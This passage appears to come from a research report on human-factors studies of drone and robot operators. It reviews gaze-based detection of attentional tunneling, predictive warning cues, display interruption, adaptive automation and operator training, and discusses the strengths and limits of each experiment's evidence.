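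Software can also choose which person should respond. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, one at a remote screen and the other near the robot with an augmented-reality headset. The robot assigned each failure to one of them, who had to pause other work to fix it. The method divided the total repair time between the two operators. In a fleet, similar software could send drone B's request to a second operator while the first struggles with drone A. But the study used only one robot, so no other vehicle was waiting during a repair.

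## Detecting fixation and interrupting it

Software that chooses the next vehicle usually waits for the operator to finish with the current one, which doesn't help when the operator has already spent five minutes on drone A and won't stop soon. Researchers in Toulouse and at the US Naval Research Laboratory have worked on this problem more directly, using signs such as eye movements to detect when an operator is neglecting something and testing ways to interrupt.

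### Signs of tunneling

A computer has to infer tunneling from measurements of the operator because it can't observe attention. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, recorded the eye movements and heart rates of people operating a ground robot. They expected a tunneled operator to move their eyes less, look at one place for longer and check fewer parts of the screen.

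When the robot's battery ran low, most members of the group that got no special help missed the warnings. That group spent 91% of its looking time on the camera picture and shifted its gaze between parts of the screen about a third less often than just before the failure.

The same group's heart rate rose to 11 beats a minute above its resting level, compared with less than two in a group that got help. But the researchers doubt heart rate would work well in a live detector, because emotion also affects it, it varies a great deal from person to person, and changes over a few seconds are hard to pick out. They prefer eye tracking, which also shows where on the screen attention is stuck.

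Missed actions are the easiest sign of fixation to monitor, because the software already logs what the operator does. If drone B reached the end of its route 40 seconds ago and the operator hasn't responded, something may be wrong. But B has been waiting all that time, and the log doesn't show whether the operator is fixated on drone A, overloaded, or daydreaming.

### How a gaze detector works

Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, proposed a new algorithm for finding fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and derived measures of tunneling from them. They applied it to a robot supervision task. A detector of this general kind needs five steps:

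1. An eye tracker records where the operator is looking. In the drone experiments by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, it took 250 readings a second.
2. Software groups the readings into fixations. Gartenberg and colleagues counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within a radius of 50 pixels for 60 milliseconds, or 15 readings in a row.
3. The software assigns each fixation to an area of the screen. Dehais and colleagues used eight areas, including the camera picture, the map and the battery gauge, plus a ninth for everything else.
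4. It calculates a few measures for the last stretch of time, such as the share of looking time on each area, the number of areas visited, and the number of moves between areas per minute.
5. It compares those measures with a limit, or passes them to a program that has learned from examples what tunneling looks like.

The last step is the hardest, because someone has to decide which examples count as tunneling. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019) used recordings of 13 people doing simulated piloting tasks to test whether tunneling shows up in the self-affinity of the gaze signal, which is roughly how similar its fluctuations look over short and long periods. The scenarios varied mental workload in the hope of sometimes causing tunneling, so a program trained on such examples could easily learn to recognize high workload instead.

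Even a detector that recognized a narrowed gaze perfectly would raise false alarms, because an operator is sometimes right to look at one drone for a long time. The software also needs a measure of how urgently the other drones need attention.

Because tunneling is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they can with fault alerts. If an operator is tunneled for 20 of every 1,000 minutes, a detector that recognizes 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If each alarm removes the picture the operator is using, such a detector does more harm than good.

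People's normal habits may also differ, as they seemed to in the 2026 Attune study, so a detector may need a separate baseline for each operator. Neither that study nor the 2025 helicopter study by Shillig and colleagues tried to detect tunneling as it happened.

### Predicting which drone will be damaged

The Naval Research Laboratory's system predicts whether the operator will get to a particular drone in time, without determining whether they are tunneled. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues based it on fan-out in *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014). The usual fan-out formula gives one number for a whole fleet, but their model updates its prediction from moment to moment based on the situation and the operator's gaze.

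In the simulator that Gartenberg and colleagues used with this model, five drones flew in straight lines to targets on a map. The map also had 18 circular hazard areas, and every four seconds one of them jumped to a new place, so a safe route could become dangerous. The operator could steer a drone around a hazard or give it another target. When a drone reached its target, the operator searched a photograph for an object such as a ship or a car.

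The model uses three quantities, each adapted from a term in the fan-out formula:

- Neglect time becomes the time between a drone's path first crossing a hazard and the drone's predicted arrival there.
- Wait time from lost awareness becomes the time the operator takes to look at the drone, the hazard or the target involved.
- Queue wait becomes the number of times the operator's eyes rest on unrelated objects.

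Every half second, the software combined these into a probability that the drone would be damaged. Once the probability passed a threshold, the hazard flashed blue. For example, if drone B was approaching a hazard and the operator kept looking only at drone A's route, the predicted risk to B would rise until the hazard flashed.

Breslow and colleagues report that cues from the model halved the rate of damage compared with no cues. The model also still predicted well in variants of the original task. But a comparison with no cues can't show whether the eye tracking was necessary, since an ordinary alert might have worked just as well.

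Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with students, who each completed two ten-minute sessions. The first, with 22 people in the analysis, compared cues on the threatened hazard with cues that appeared at similar times on a randomly chosen hazard. The second, with 45 people, compared the gaze-based cue with a simpler one that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, wherever the operator was looking.

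| Experiment | Cue | Average number of times drones took damage |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gaze-based, on the right hazard | 1.86 |
| First | Gaze-based, on a random hazard | 3.95 |
| Second | Gaze-based, on the right hazard | 3.77 |
| Second | As soon as a path crossed a hazard | 2.70 |

In the first experiment, damage was 53% lower with accurate cues than with random ones, a significant difference. Participants looked at 61% of the accurate cues and 25% of the random ones. The experiment had no group without cues, so part of the difference in damage may come from random cues distracting people.

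The second experiment is a better test of the eye tracking, and it showed no benefit. Average damage was lower with the simple cue, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.31), and the uncertainty is wide enough that either one could have a real advantage.

Both experiments used the same gaze-based cue and task, but the table shows that average damage with that cue was twice as high in the second, almost as high as it had been with random cues in the first. Groups of students evidently differed a lot, so the 53% figure from the first experiment shouldn't be taken as precise.

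### What a late cue costs

The gaze-based cue appeared an average of 27 seconds before a drone could reach the hazard, compared with 41 seconds for the simple cue. Waiting to see whether the operator would notice the hazard unaided therefore shortened the warning by about 14 seconds.

People acted an average of 5.5 seconds after looking at the late cue, compared with 7.3 seconds after looking at the early one. With the late cue, they also looked at the problem and then turned to something else less often, about five times per person compared with 12 for the early cue.

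With the early cue, a larger share of the mistakes were delays, in which someone saw the problem, left it for later and did not get back to it in time. With the late cue, people more often failed to look at the problem, though this difference fell short of significance (p = 0.07).

An operator who needs another 20 seconds to get drone A clear of a power line has 21 seconds left to deal with drone B if the warning comes 41 seconds ahead, but only seven if it comes 27 seconds ahead. The early cue lets the operator finish with A first, provided they remember B afterwards.

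Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that more than one cue might work better. An early cue could announce the problem, and a second could follow if the operator hadn't returned to it. Eye tracking seems better suited to triggering the second cue, since the system would not issue it when the operator was already looking at B.

These experiments are weaker evidence about tunneling during a long repair, because the students were handling many short jobs and the simulator stopped them from steering any drone while they searched a photograph. That rule, rather than a choice to stay with one drone, may have caused some of the damage.

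### Taking the picture away

A flashing cue works only if the operator notices it. The Toulouse researchers argue that adding more warnings doesn't help someone who can't shift their attention from what they are doing. Their remedy is to briefly remove what the operator is looking at and show the message there instead.

They tested this with 23 French defense staff and one real ground robot. During a mission of about four minutes, the robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target. The participant then took over with a joystick to read short messages on the front and back of the target, which required bringing the camera within 1.5 meters. Partway through, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took back control and set off for base.

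The screen showed what was happening in three places, without sound. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". The researchers had taught participants these signs and told them to let the robot go home immediately if its battery ran low. Each participant had also practiced the procedure once. The experiment therefore had a clear standard for what people should do, which many tunneling experiments lack.

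Of the 12 participants who got only these warnings, eight kept trying to read the target. The robot's behavior surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had noticed none of the three changes.

The other 11 got the remedy when the battery failed. Their camera picture disappeared for one second, then an explanation of the robot's behavior took its place for three seconds. The picture then returned, with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and ten let the robot go home. The last one knew about the battery but thought it had enough power left, and kept working on the target for 50 seconds until the experiment ended.

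All 11 people with the remedy noticed the failure, compared with four of the 12 without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few people (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.001). But the remedy both removed the picture and put a clear explanation where people were already looking, and the explanation alone might have been enough.

There is some evidence that removing the picture mattered. In the first second, before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 had already looked away from the blank space to another part of the screen. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission status and one at the map. A third group that saw the explanation over an uninterrupted picture would have settled the question.

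The later eye movements are less convincing evidence. The group with the remedy spent 60% of its time looking at the picture and checked 7.8 of the nine areas, compared with 91% and 4.7 in the other group. Part of the difference comes from the remedy itself, which removed the picture for four seconds. People who had agreed to let the robot go home also had little reason to keep studying the target.

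The battery failure triggered the remedy, with no detector to check whether the participant was fixated, so the remedy would also have interrupted people like the four in the other group who noticed the failure unaided. The experiment used only one robot, so it couldn't test whether removing drone A's picture would help an operator deal with drone B. That operator would have to work out B's situation from scratch, while the Toulouse participants already knew where their robot was and what it had been doing.

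The group has since worked on another countermeasure to tunneling, called Red Alert. ISAE-SUPAERO, the Toulouse aerospace institute, lists a 2020 paper on it by Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais.

### When the interruption is the danger

An operator may fixate on a drone because it is about to crash, and taking away the picture at that moment could cause the crash. A drone flying at 10 meters a second covers 40 meters in the four seconds that the Toulouse participants spent without a picture. Their robot could stop, and a hovering drone might be able to as well, but a fixed-wing drone can't.

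The operator also needs time to resume the interrupted work. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, found that people took 3.8 seconds to restart a complex task after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. Full recovery may take longer, because people can click on something before they fully remember what they were doing.

The experiments on interrupting operators do not answer this objection, because they measured little of the harm. In the Toulouse experiment, the right response to the low battery was to abandon the target, so the interruption could not disrupt anything important. Gartenberg and colleagues told students to deal with as many targets as possible and to avoid damage, but compared the groups on damage and responses to the cues, not on targets handled. A cue that protected one drone by slowing work on another would therefore have looked like a success.

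Dehais and colleagues describe removing information as a last option for when ordinary alerts have failed, and would limit it to severe hazards such as an imminent collision. They also want a reliable analysis of the situation to decide when to trigger it. Their experiment did not need one, because the experimenter already knew that the robot had to go home.

The participant who carried on with the target shows that an operator can receive the message and still disagree. The researchers mention an earlier flight simulator experiment in which two of 13 pilots who got a countermeasure continued to land although they knew it was dangerous. Although those look like bad decisions, the freedom to ignore a countermeasure would protect drone A when the software is wrong about which emergency matters more. Crandall and colleagues, for similar reasons, wanted models to guide operators' choices rather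 than dictate them.

A gentler interruption might avoid some of the harm. According to Altmann and Trafton's theory, a short warning before an interruption lets people prepare to return to their task, and it should help if they can still see the task during the warning. Suddenly blanking the picture removes both the warning and the view of the task. Trafton, Altmann and Brock (2005), in *Huh, what was I doing?*, found that people resumed faster when a red arrow marked their last action. People resumed more slowly with a subtler reminder, the cursor left in the same place, than with the arrow.

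Software for a fleet could combine these ideas. It could first show the message about B on top of A's picture, and remove the picture only if the operator still didn't respond and B was in serious danger. When the operator came back to A, a marker could show the last point they had drawn on its route. That would make it easier to resume work on A, but it wouldn't help a drone that needed steering during the interruption.

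### Taking over some of the work

Automation can also reduce neglect by doing part of the operator's job, without interrupting them. Adaptive automation does this only when the operator seems to need help. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) discusses how to design such support for people who supervise several robots.

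*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) studied a version of adaptive automation that tracks how well the operator detects changes on the display and takes over a task when detection gets worse. For example, if a drone operator started missing new symbols on the map, software could begin picking out targets in the camera pictures.

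One advantage of this over a gaze detector is that the system doesn't have to distinguish tunneling from overload. Either can cause missed changes, and less work could help with both. But if the operator has tunneled on drone A's puzzling fault, taking over the target search may only free up more attention for the fault.

Adaptive automation may help partly because any change in the automation gets the operator's attention. Researchers tested this in 2013 in a simulation of several drones, comparing automation that followed the operator's performance with automation that changed on a timer. Performance did not differ significantly between the two. That weakens the case for elaborate triggers, although a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that timing is unimportant.

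The choice of which task to automate also matters. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) compared constant and workload-adaptive versions of an audible alert and a driving aid for the operator of a ground robot whose main task was visually demanding. In this line of research, the alert improved performance but increased effort and time pressure, while the driving aid seemed to make operators disengage. Making the driving aid adaptive raised their workload and worsened their performance.

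Some evidence also supports giving help selectively. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018) tested a tool that helped ship operators spot what had changed. The tool unexpectedly increased workload when operators had not been interrupted. In *Adaptive ground control system of multiple-UAV operators in a simulated environment* (2019), Lim, Choi and colleagues measured operators' pupils and gaze, which suggested a lower workload with an adaptive control station. A lower workload may make tunneling less likely, but it doesn't show that operators neglected fewer drones.

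RoboLeader, an agent developed by the US Army Research Laboratory, gives operators more permanent help. It takes the operator's instructions and coordinates the robots, so the operator has less need to deal with them one at a time. This removes many of the occasions for getting stuck on one robot, but the operator has to trust the agent to report any robot that needs a person.

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested several levels of automation in a simulation where participants managed a convoy's route and looked for nearby threats. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload. However, participants with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level than at the one below it, while those with low spatial ability kept improving.

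Only participants who considered themselves good at controlling their attention benefited from more automation. This is worrying if those who considered themselves poor at it are also more prone to tunneling, because RoboLeader would then not have helped the operators who needed it most. However, the study measured attentional control with a questionnaire and was not designed to measure fixation on one robot.

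### Training operators to look away

Training would not require a detector or interrupt operators during the mission. Wickens and colleagues believed that a small prize was enough to stop student pilots from tunneling in their two-drone experiment. If they were right, people have some control over tunneling, so training could work.

TiER1 Performance's *Focusing Attention on What Matters Most* describes ATTICUS, a trainer the company began developing for US Navy drone operators in 2016. Trainees practice six tasks in a simulated control station. The software highlights the displays they should check and gives feedback on how they scan the screen, set priorities and handle interruptions. Instructors can adjust the missions and decide how much help each trainee gets.

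TiER1, the developer, says that this leads to safer and more effective missions but gives no trial results, and this report has no published measurement of ATTICUS to cite. A convincing trial would give trained and untrained operators an unfamiliar emergency on drone A, with the highlighting switched off, and measure how long they left drone B unchecked. Trainees who had only learned to follow the highlights would do no better than untrained operators.
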